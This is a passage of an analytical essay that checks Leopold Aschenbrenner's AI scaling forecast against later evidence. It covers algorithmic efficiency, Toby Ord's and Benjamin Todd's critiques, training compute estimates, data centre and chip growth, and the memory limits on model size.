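The third and fifth steps both draw on better methods, so the same improvement could count twice, as algorithmic efficiency and as unhobbling. Whether it does depends on how one measures efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines the gain as the reduction in training compute needed to reach a given capability. That figure excludes post-training improvements if the capability is a base model's loss, but includes them if it is a finished chatbot's score on a mathematics test.

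Some of Aschenbrenner's evidence is of the second sort. He estimates that the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH fell by nearly 3 OOMs in less than two years, and offers this as a sign of how fast algorithms improve. The comparison starts with Minerva, a Google model that answered each question 64 times and took the most common answer, and ends with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheap finished chatbot. Later in the chapter, he credits post-training with raising GPT-4's score on the same test from about 50% to 72%, but this time he treats the gain as an example of unhobbling. He warns that the cost of running a model may not track the cost of training one.

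A 2021 experiment with the board game Hex found that 1.2 OOMs more compute during play could replace 1 OOM of training compute. Aschenbrenner notes that at that rate, 4 OOMs more thinking would be worth about 3 OOMs of pretraining. He doesn't add those 3 OOMs to the other 5 in his total for the second jump, which leaves out unhobbling, as his total for the first jump did.

The comparison between the two jumps is therefore consistent. Double counting affects his confidence more than his total, because the price evidence makes the efficiency trend look better supported than it is. His rate of 0.5 OOMs a year rests mainly on studies of image-recognition and language models, and those studies don't use chatbot prices. However, the compute a laboratory uses to teach a model to reason is not available for pretraining, so the two sources of progress partly compete.

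### What does each tenfold increase buy?

The philosopher Toby Ord disputes the value of the OOMs in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He restates the 2020 scaling law by defining accuracy as one divided by loss. The compute needed then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow so steeply. Each visible step in the GPT series needed about 70 times more compute, which Ord writes would be a sign of failure in most fields.

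Under the 2020 law, each jump of 5 OOMs in Aschenbrenner's forecast multiplies the loss by 0.56. A loss of 4.0 would fall to 2.25 in the first jump and to 1.27 in the second, so the second improvement is a little over half the size of the first. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the second improvement is only about an eighth the size of the first, because part of the loss can never disappear.

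*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the gains from the transformer and from Chinchilla's rebalancing grew with the size of the training run. Ord therefore goes too far when he argues that better algorithms only divide the compute needed by a constant, without changing the shape of the curve.

But the forecast can hold even if each further reduction in loss takes far more compute. Aschenbrenner claims that equal multiples of compute have produced comparable gains in what models can do, without claiming that they reduce loss by equal amounts. He also argues that test scores follow smooth trends when plotted the right way. A small reduction in loss may matter a great deal when loss is already low, just as the last few percentage points of accuracy per digit decide whether a long sum comes out right. No law guarantees that it will, though, and this is the weakest part of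 the argument.

Ord finds progress per dollar poor but progress per year impressive. Companies could afford to multiply their spending many times, and more capable systems might repay even enormous costs. The steep rise in costs therefore limits how long the growth can last, and Aschenbrenner agrees that it cannot last far into the 2030s.

A year later, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord said he was neutral on whether the scaling laws would keep holding. New ways of using compute might take over as old ones ran out, but nobody could count on their arriving in time. He expected compute scaling to become perhaps half as important to progress as it had been since 2020, with appreciable slowing from 2027. The slowdown would overlap with only the last year of Aschenbrenner's forecast.

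### Todd's version: more drivers, later dates

In 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a similar case with more evidence. By then OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train models to reason, rewarding them for correct answers to problems that a program can check. Todd therefore divided what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling into three drivers.

| | Aschenbrenner (June 2024) | Todd (2025) |
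|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Compute, algorithmic efficiency, unhobbling | Larger base models, reinforcement learning, longer thinking, better agent software |
| Growth in effective compute | About 10× a year | About 12× a year |
| Total beyond GPT-4 | 100,000× (best guess) | 300,000× |
| Reached by | End of 2027 | Around 2028 |
| Growth in inputs slows | Early 2030s | 2028 to 2032 |

Todd's annual 12× combines fourfold growth in compute with threefold growth in efficiency. At that rate, reaching 300,000× takes about five years, with physical compute contributing a factor of 1,000. He estimates that the final training run would cost around $6 billion and the cluster $60 billion. His total covers an extra year but differs from the other estimate by only half an order of magnitude.

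Aschenbrenner and Todd differ more on what happens if pretraining stalls. Aschenbrenner thinks running out of text could end the whole advance unless researchers find a new method. Todd thinks they already have one, in which models generate solutions to checkable problems and developers train the next model on the correct ones. He estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, spent only about $1 million on the reinforcement learning for its R1 model, which leaves room for a thousandfold increase in spending. The total scale-up is much less certain, and his estimate for the end of 2028 ranges from 400× to 400,000×.

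Todd extrapolates test results rather than school ages. One of them is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given success rate. He projected a horizon of about six hours for the end of 2026 and several weeks for the end of 2028. He also answers the worry that errors accumulate over many steps, arguing that a modest gain in reliability can make a useless agent useful. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time.

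Todd thinks the strongest objection is that this training works only where answers are easy to check. Models might become superhuman at well-defined problems but remain poor at long, vague ones that depend on context, such as deciding what to research. If coding is half of an engineer's job, doing it ten times faster only about doubles the engineer's output. He gives roughly even odds that AI will have transformative effects by around 2030 or that progress will slow, and says his estimate moves between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

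## Has training compute kept growing as fast as projected?

Training compute, the first of Aschenbrenner's drivers, is the easiest to plot as a trend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. If training compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year from March 2023, it would reach 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026 and about 5 × 10²⁷ at the end of 2027, roughly 250 times GPT-4's compute.

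### The largest runs against the line

The last column divides each model's compute by the line's value on the model's release date, so 1 means exactly on schedule. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes the Grok models.

| Model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Basis | Relative to the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI estimate, high precision | 2.4 |
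| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI estimate, low precision | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI estimate, speculative | 0.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI estimate | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | probably less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI judgement | no figure |
| Largest Claude model | 2026 | about 1.3 × 10²⁷ | guess from hardware | about 1.4 at mid-year |
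| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI estimate | 0.8 |
| Gemini 4 (Google) | 2026 | none public | none | no figure |

None of these totals comes from the company that trained the model. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and it took only one total directly from the developer, that of Inflection-2, a minor chatbot model from 2023. Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's database, notes that about half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The seven highest entries in its data all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic is probably absent from these seven more because data is missing than because its training runs were small.

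The guess for Anthropic assumes 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, running for three months. Anthropic had access to a site of that size by the end of 2025. There is even less information about Google. Epoch AI could say only that Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

The training compute figure for GPT-4.5 may be several times too low. Epoch AI appears to have inferred it from the model's test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tried on models with known compute. (Such estimates also can't be used as evidence that more compute makes better models, since they assume it.) A few months later, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train and that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less. At Grok 4's price per operation,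 even $200 million would have bought 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is on the trend line.

Even the better estimates are rough. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives 90% ranges of a factor of 3 either way for figures marked "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". So GPT-6 Astra's shortfall of a fifth is far too small to count as a departure from the projection.

Estimated training compute grew 45-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra over three and a half years, or 3.0 times a year, just under the projected 3.2. Growth over longer periods has been faster. Compute for notable models of all kinds has grown about 4.3 times a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, and Epoch AI estimates that compute for leading language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) separately estimates 3.5 times a year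 by multiplying the yearly growth in spending (2.6) by the yearly gain in computation per dollar (1.35). Aschenbrenner's projection therefore looked cautious compared with past growth, and growth since GPT-4 has slowed to roughly the rate he assumed.

Growth has also been uneven. xAI moved above the projection in early 2025, but the compute used in the largest known run then less than doubled between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, while the projection rose nearly fourfold. To match the projection at the end of 2027, the largest run has to grow 5.6-fold in under 16 months.

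The biggest runs also didn't always produce the best models. Epoch AI calculated in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than 3 times GPT-4's compute, while the projection had already reached 18 times. For most of that period, people using the best available model got very little of the projected growth in compute.

### The audit of June 2025

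A year after Aschenbrenner published his forecast, an outside reviewer checked it against public data. For raw compute, the reviewer used the same method as the table above, starting from GPT-4, projecting growth of half an OOM per year to each model's release date, and measuring the gap in OOMs between that projection and the model's estimated compute. Most of the estimates came from Epoch AI.

Only xAI's Grok 3 was above the line, by about 0.4 OOMs. Claude Opus 4 was 0.24 OOMs below it, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 were 0.2 to 0.5 below. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training at the time, was furthest behind, at 0.76 below. The reviewer suggested that counting the overhead of coordinating thousands of chips might bring Behemoth close to the line. This is unconvincing because such overhead mostly leaves chips idle, which lowers the number of useful operations per second without adding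 to the operations a run needs. The reviewer also made no similar correction to the other models.

The reviewer estimated that algorithmic progress added 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. That estimate spread the gains over 15 months, but 27 months had passed since GPT-4, and the longer period gives only 0.24 to 0.44 OOMs a year. The reviewer put unhobbling gains at about 0.56 OOMs a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9, and warned that adding up such gains is not rigorous.

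The reviewer found that total investment, chip production and electricity demand were on schedule, while AI revenue was several months late. The largest single training jobs ran on 100,000 to 150,000 H100s, but the forecast called for about 300,000 by mid-2025. The reviewer blamed the shortfall on networking, cooling and power delivery, since companies had bought enough chips.

The overall verdict was that the evidence roughly supported the forecast. For raw compute, that was generous in June 2025, when one developer was ahead of the forecast and three were behind it. GPT-6 Astra has since brought the record close to the forecast.

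### From chips to FLOP

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak operations per second, the share of that peak achieved in practice (utilisation), and the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips are often idle while data arrives from memory or other chips, and because hardware failures interrupt the run.

For GPT-6 Astra, the first of these numbers is public. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, added that they were Grace Blackwell chips and that there were plans to bring 400,000 online for what comes next. A Blackwell chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If OpenAI used all 400,000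 for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the run would come to:

400,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

With 100,000 chips, the same calculation gives 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. This only weakly confirms the estimate, because Epoch AI may have multiplied similar numbers, and OpenAI has not disclosed the length of the run or the utilisation. A 60-day run at 30% utilisation would have used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while a 150-day run at 50% with 8-bit numbers would have used about 3 × 10²⁷.

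Numerical precision affects the compute estimate because a Blackwell chip performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP at either precision. If OpenAI trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic, the 400,000-chip run would count as 6.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, above the projected line for the end of 2027. GPT-4's A100 chips didn't support 8-bit training of this kind, so part of any growth since then comes from switching to faster, less precise operations.

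### Sites, spending and power

Epoch AI compares sites with different chips by converting their capacity into H100-equivalents, counting a Blackwell chip as about 2.5. It compiled the following record holders in June 2026, so the later rows list what was planned at the time.

| Date | Largest AI data centre | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | 300,000 |
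| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (planned) | Colossus 2, Memphis | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 (planned) | Google Goodnight | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 (planned) | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million |

The computing power of the largest cluster has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3 times a year, or about half an order of magnitude. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a slower rate for earlier machines, with a doubling every nine months. Aschenbrenner expected the largest cluster to grow from 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to about a million in 2026, when it would use 1 gigawatt (GW) of power, and construction has kept to that schedule. However, New Carlisle had 300,000 H100-equivalents in the same month that the audit found no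 training job of that size.

The gap was in how companies used their sites, and it has persisted. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, a quarter of what Aschenbrenner had projected for the largest cluster of 2026.

The next table compares growth rates further up the supply chain, all from Epoch AI. Most come from *AI scaling*, a running list of Epoch AI's findings. The figure for site power is from *AI data centers*, and those for OpenAI's computing power and capital spending are from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

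| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Projected training compute | 3.2× |
| Computing capacity of the largest site | 3.3× |
| Power capacity of the largest site | 2.3× |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023 to 2025 | about 4× |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× |
| AI computing capacity sold worldwide each quarter | 2.5× |
| Capital spending by the large cloud companies | 1.7× |

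Newer chips do more work per watt and per dollar, so computing capacity can grow faster than power or capital spending. OpenAI and Anthropic are also growing faster than the supply of chips, so they are taking a larger share of it. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

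OpenAI has also disclosed that the data centres it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so capacity roughly tripled each year. Its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW, capacity would grow 2.5 times a year, a little slower than before.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

A final training run uses only a small part of a large developer's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI. The ranges are wide, with Google DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, OpenAI's fleet could have performed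 about 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 4% of that, and the share would be smaller if the chips OpenAI added in 2026 were counted.

About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference (running finished models for users). The other half went to research and development, and Epoch AI's earlier work on 2024 suggests that most of this was for experiments and the rest for final training runs. Laboratories use experiments to find out which data, designs and training methods are worth using in a big run, so they can't simply cancel them to free up chips.

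Reinforcement learning has changed how developers divide the final training run's compute between pretraining and post-training. Until about September 2024, they typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. With the new methods for training models to reason, tripling the small post-training budget could improve a model at least as much as tripling the large pretraining budget. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training could match a model with $200 million of the older kind of pretraining.

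This explains GPT-5's position in the first table. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so it could probably have afforded a larger final run. But reinforcement learning on a model of GPT-4.5's size would have needed more experiments and training problems than OpenAI had ready, and its rivals were moving ahead. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-5 would be a temporary departure from the trend, and GPT-6 Astra confirmed this. By one estimate, developers were increasing reinforcement-learning compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, two such increases make it as large as pretraining, after which further growth requires a bigger total budget.

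The same competition for chips explains why no known run reached 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of that year. A run of that size would have needed at least 200,000 chips, probably more, and might have occupied about half the fleet for three months. Josh You called such a run "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI needed the chips for its users and its experiments.

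### How large can a run be by the end of 2027?

The biggest planned sites will open too late to train a model for release in 2027. A 100-day run has to begin by early September for a December release, and the first site planned to reach 2 million H100-equivalents opens in October. Until then, the largest site will probably be Colossus 2, which xAI aims to expand to about 1.4 million. The table assumes a 100-day run at 40% utilisation on a single site.

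| Cluster | H100-equivalents | 16-bit run, FLOP | 8-bit run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 Blackwell chips | 1.0 million | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 6.9 × 10²⁷ |
| All of an expanded Colossus 2 | 1.4 million | 4.8 × 10²⁷ | 9.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Needed for 3 OOMs beyond GPT-4 in 16-bit | 6.1 million | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 4.2 × 10²⁸ |

The 2 OOMs of compute growth that Aschenbrenner called "very likely" would mean a training run of 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is little more than twice GPT-6 Astra's compute and is well within reach. A run of that size would take the 400,000 chips about five months in 16-bit arithmetic, or under three months in 8-bit. The 3 OOMs he called "plausible" are very unlikely by the deadline. Even in 8-bit arithmetic, that run would need about 3 million H100-equivalents, and sites that large will be ready too late, although a company with fast enough links between sites could spread the run over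 several smaller ones.

Plans for individual sites also change. In December 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) projected that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would have room for more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. Six months later, Epoch AI's table listed only about a quarter of the capacity needed for that, and other companies' sites were expected to become the largest instead.

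Power slowed the largest clusters in 2025, but it doesn't rule out a run of this size. With their supporting equipment, 400,000 Blackwell chips draw roughly 0.8 to 1 GW, and New Carlisle already has about 1.1 GW. Money doesn't rule it out either. At Grok 4's price per operation, a run of 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cost $3.5 billion, a small part of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Lenders were willing to fund expansion even before that growth. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion.

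Chips are scarcer. Epoch AI reports that the chip capacity sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing about 6 times in 2023. In 2025 the bottlenecks were memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Enough chips exist for one very large run, but they are hard to set aside because demand from users appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power. The large cloud companies planned nearly $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, and according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) that still didn't buy enough compute to meet demand. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of the year.

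Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That is at most $50,000 per H100-equivalent per year. At that rate, a million H100-equivalents could earn up to $14 billion from outside customers in 100 days, four times the $3.5 billion that a training run using them for that long would cost at Grok 4's price. A company will make such a run only if it expects the better model to be worth more than the customers and experiments the run displaces. Through 2027, this opportunity cost will limit training runs before anything else does, and it makes a run of 2 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP more likely than one at the top of the feasible range.

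After that, money becomes a harder limit. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so for now they can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes 80% within five years. From then on, they could grow only as fast as total production. Continued fourfold growth would require the world's AI capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

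## Could a model have a thousand times GPT-4's parameters?

GPT-4 reportedly has 1.8 trillion total parameters, so a model a thousand times larger would have 1.8 quadrillion. Nobody will release one by the end of 2027. The hardware expected that year could serve models of up to about 80 trillion parameters at a useful speed, and the training runs that companies are likely to make suggest a size nearer 20 trillion. On optimistic assumptions, a 1.8-quadrillion-parameter model might become practical around 2030. Size also stopped tracking quality soon after GPT-4, when the best models shrank for about two years while still improving.

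### Why the flagships shrank

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters to the race for faster processor clock speeds, which had turned out to be a dead end. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* cited the remark in late 2024, when outsiders had begun to notice that models were getting smaller.

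The main evidence came from prices and speeds, which Erdil (2024) used to estimate model sizes in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo generated at most about 55 tokens per second per user, while GPT-4o generated 100 to 150. Erdil calculated that GPT-4 would have to shrink to about an eighth of its size to match GPT-4o's speed and price on Nvidia H200 chips, assuming $3 per chip-hour. That suggested GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and cost $15 per million output tokens, which suggested about 400 billion.

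These estimates depend on profit margins that outsiders can only guess. Open-weight models give firmer evidence because their developers publish the parameters. At the end of 2024 the best of them were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both beat the original GPT-4 on a combination of benchmarks.

The cost of serving users explains most of the change. Demand rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, and heavy use favours small models trained for longer than is compute-optimal. Developers also used distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Reasoning models made small size more useful, because a model that writes ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees has to write quickly and cheaply. Finally, developers could spend extra training compute on generating better training text instead of on a bigger network.

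Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because the move to Chinchilla's proportions could happen only once and very small models have limits. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4.

### Growth resumes

Open-weight models grew first. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, with 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters. DeepSeek followed with V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. In July 2026 Moonshot published a model with 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. The model scored just below the leading closed models of the time on many benchmarks, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, and generated 62 tokens per second.

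The size of closed models is harder to estimate. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic disclosed Claude Fable 5's price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but not its parameter count. The price alone doesn't show how large the model is, because it also depends on Anthropic's profit margin.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) instead estimates a model's size from its knowledge of obscure facts. A model has to store the year in which an obscure university was founded, because it can't work out the year as it could the answer to a sum. Experiments suggest that a model holds only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li therefore wrote 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and tested 93 open-weight models of known size. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score, and this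 relationship can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

The method gives only rough estimates. When Li left out one open model at a time and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, but the 90% range extends a factor of 3.2 either way. Above a trillion parameters, the fitted line is based on only two models. Declining to answer questions can also make a model look smaller than it is. Recent versions of Claude Opus decline more often, and their estimated size falls from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to the refusals.

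The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. For *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, two reviewers reran the paper's code and found that it rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This raised small models' scores and inflated the size estimates for large models. The reviewers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. When they corrected both problems, the estimate fell to 1.5 trillion. They presented this figure as a sign that the method was fragile, not as a better estimate, though they thought the core idea was sound. Li's revised version, which no longer penalises wrong answers, gives 4.7 trillion.

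| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | leak |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | unknown | price and speed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | unknown | price and speed |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | published |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | published |
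| GPT-5 | 2025 | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion | unknown | factual recall |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 1.5 to 15 trillion | unknown | factual recall |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 1.1 to 11 trillion | unknown | factual recall |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | published |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | published |

The two methods disagree about how much models shrank. On Li's questions, GPT-4 scored 68.6% and GPT-4o 65.4%, which would make GPT-4o a little over 60% of GPT-4's size instead of an eighth. The error ranges are wide enough that either estimate could be right, but models may have shrunk less than prices suggested. The ranges are also too wide to settle Erdil's 80% forecast, because the range for GPT-5 runs from a third of GPT-4's size to more than three times it.

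Parameter counts have grown only modestly since GPT-4, even on the generous estimates. According to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026), the consultancy Omdia calculated that the parameter counts of frontier models had grown more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021 but only about 5% a year since then. That calculation predates Kimi K3, but Kimi K3 has only about 1.6 times as many total parameters as GPT-4 and little more than a third as many active ones.

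### Three ways to reach 1.8 quadrillion

A developer could increase the parameters alone, increase both parameters and training text, or add experts, only a few of which process each token. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of the first two. The table treats GPT-4 as a dense model with 280 billion parameters and extrapolates the formula far beyond the training runs used to fit it.

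| | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute, FLOP | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 280 billion | 13 trillion | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.901 |
| Parameters × 1,000 | 280 trillion | 13 trillion | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1.855 |
| Same compute, parameters and text × 32 | 8.9 trillion | 411 trillion | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1.842 |
| Parameters and text × 1,000 | 280 trillion | 13 quadrillion | 2 × 10³¹ | 1.824 |

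Giving a model a thousand times GPT-4's parameters without adding training data would take a thousand times the compute, because compute grows in proportion to parameters. If training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, training runs will reach that level, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, in 2029. But a model trained on only 13 trillion tokens can't get below a loss of 1.850, however large it is, because adding parameters doesn't reduce the loss term for finite data. A model with a thirtieth as many parameters, trained on 32 times as much text, would do better with the same compute, so no developer with that much compute would choose the larger model.

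Scaling the text along with the parameters would bring the loss within 0.01 of the lowest the formula allows, but it takes a million times GPT-4's compute and far more text than anyone has. If compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4's level, it reaches that amount in 2035. At the faster average since 2020 given in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, it would get there from GPT-6 Astra's level in late 2032. The cost is a reason to doubt either date. At the price per operation that xAI paid for Grok 4, the run would cost about $20 trillion. Chips have been delivering 49% more performance per dollar each year, and if that continues for a decade, the cost falls to around $400 billion.

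Training compute in a mixture of experts depends on active parameters, so adding experts raises the total parameter count with much less extra compute than enlarging a dense model would. Kimi K2 has more than half as many total parameters as GPT-4, but training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, a seventh of GPT-4's compute. The French company Mistral trained Mistral Large 4 for roughly two months on 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly GPT-4's training compute.

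The ratio of total to active parameters, known as sparsity, is about 6 in GPT-4, 20 in Mistral Large 4, 27 in Kimi K3 and 31 in Kimi K2. At a sparsity of 30, a model with 1.8 quadrillion total parameters would have 60 trillion active ones. Training it on 13 trillion tokens, as many as GPT-4 used, would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is near the upper end of what could be done at a single site by late 2027.

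Such a model would be badly undertrained, with one token for every five active parameters. Experiments from early 2025 suggest that a model with a sparsity of 8 matches a dense model trained with about three times as much compute, and a model with a sparsity of 30 matches one trained with about six times as much. Nearly quadrupling the number of experts therefore only doubles the benefit. These sparser models also need about three and six times as much text per active parameter as a dense model. Adding experts is still the cheapest way to reach a very high parameter count, but the developer needs enough memory to hold them.

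### Why memory sets the limit

Running a model is mostly a matter of moving parameters from memory to processors, and five facts tie the size of a practical model to the hardware of its day:

1. Every parameter takes up space. At 4 bits each, a compact format for serving, 1.8 quadrillion parameters fill 900 terabytes (TB).
2. They have to sit in high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack right beside the processor. Ordinary memory is cheaper but far too slow. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of the fast kind.
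3. The chips must read the parameters again for each new token. One token uses only a few experts, but a company serves many users at once, and between them they need nearly all the experts. Each pass therefore reads almost the whole model.
4. The fastest links join only a limited group of chips, eight in an H100 server and 72 in a Blackwell rack. A bigger model has to be spread over several groups, and every token passes through them in turn.
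5. About half the memory has to hold the model's working record of users' conversations.

An independent forecaster quantified these constraints in 2026. If users want 80 tokens per second and the model produces three per pass, by drafting a few ahead and checking them together, each pass has to finish in 37.5 milliseconds. If reading a group's entire memory takes T milliseconds, reading the parameters takes T/2 in each group, and reading the relevant conversation records adds another T/2 over the whole chain. With N groups, a pass therefore takes (N + 1) × T/2 milliseconds.

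Nvidia's GB200 racks have a T of 24 milliseconds. A chain of two racks takes 36 milliseconds, which is just fast enough, and a chain of three takes 48, which is too slow. At 4 bits per parameter, with half the memory set aside, a chain can hold one parameter per byte of its total memory. Two racks with 14 TB each can therefore serve a model of about 27 trillion parameters.

| Hardware | Year of wide use | Fast memory per group | T | Longest chain | Largest model, total parameters |
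|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 2023 | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 2024 | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 2025 | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 2026 | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 2027 | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra rack | 2028 | 110 TB | 12–13 ms | 4 | 442 trillion |
| Feynman, eight linked racks | 2029 | 590 TB | 16 ms | 3 | 1.7 quadrillion |
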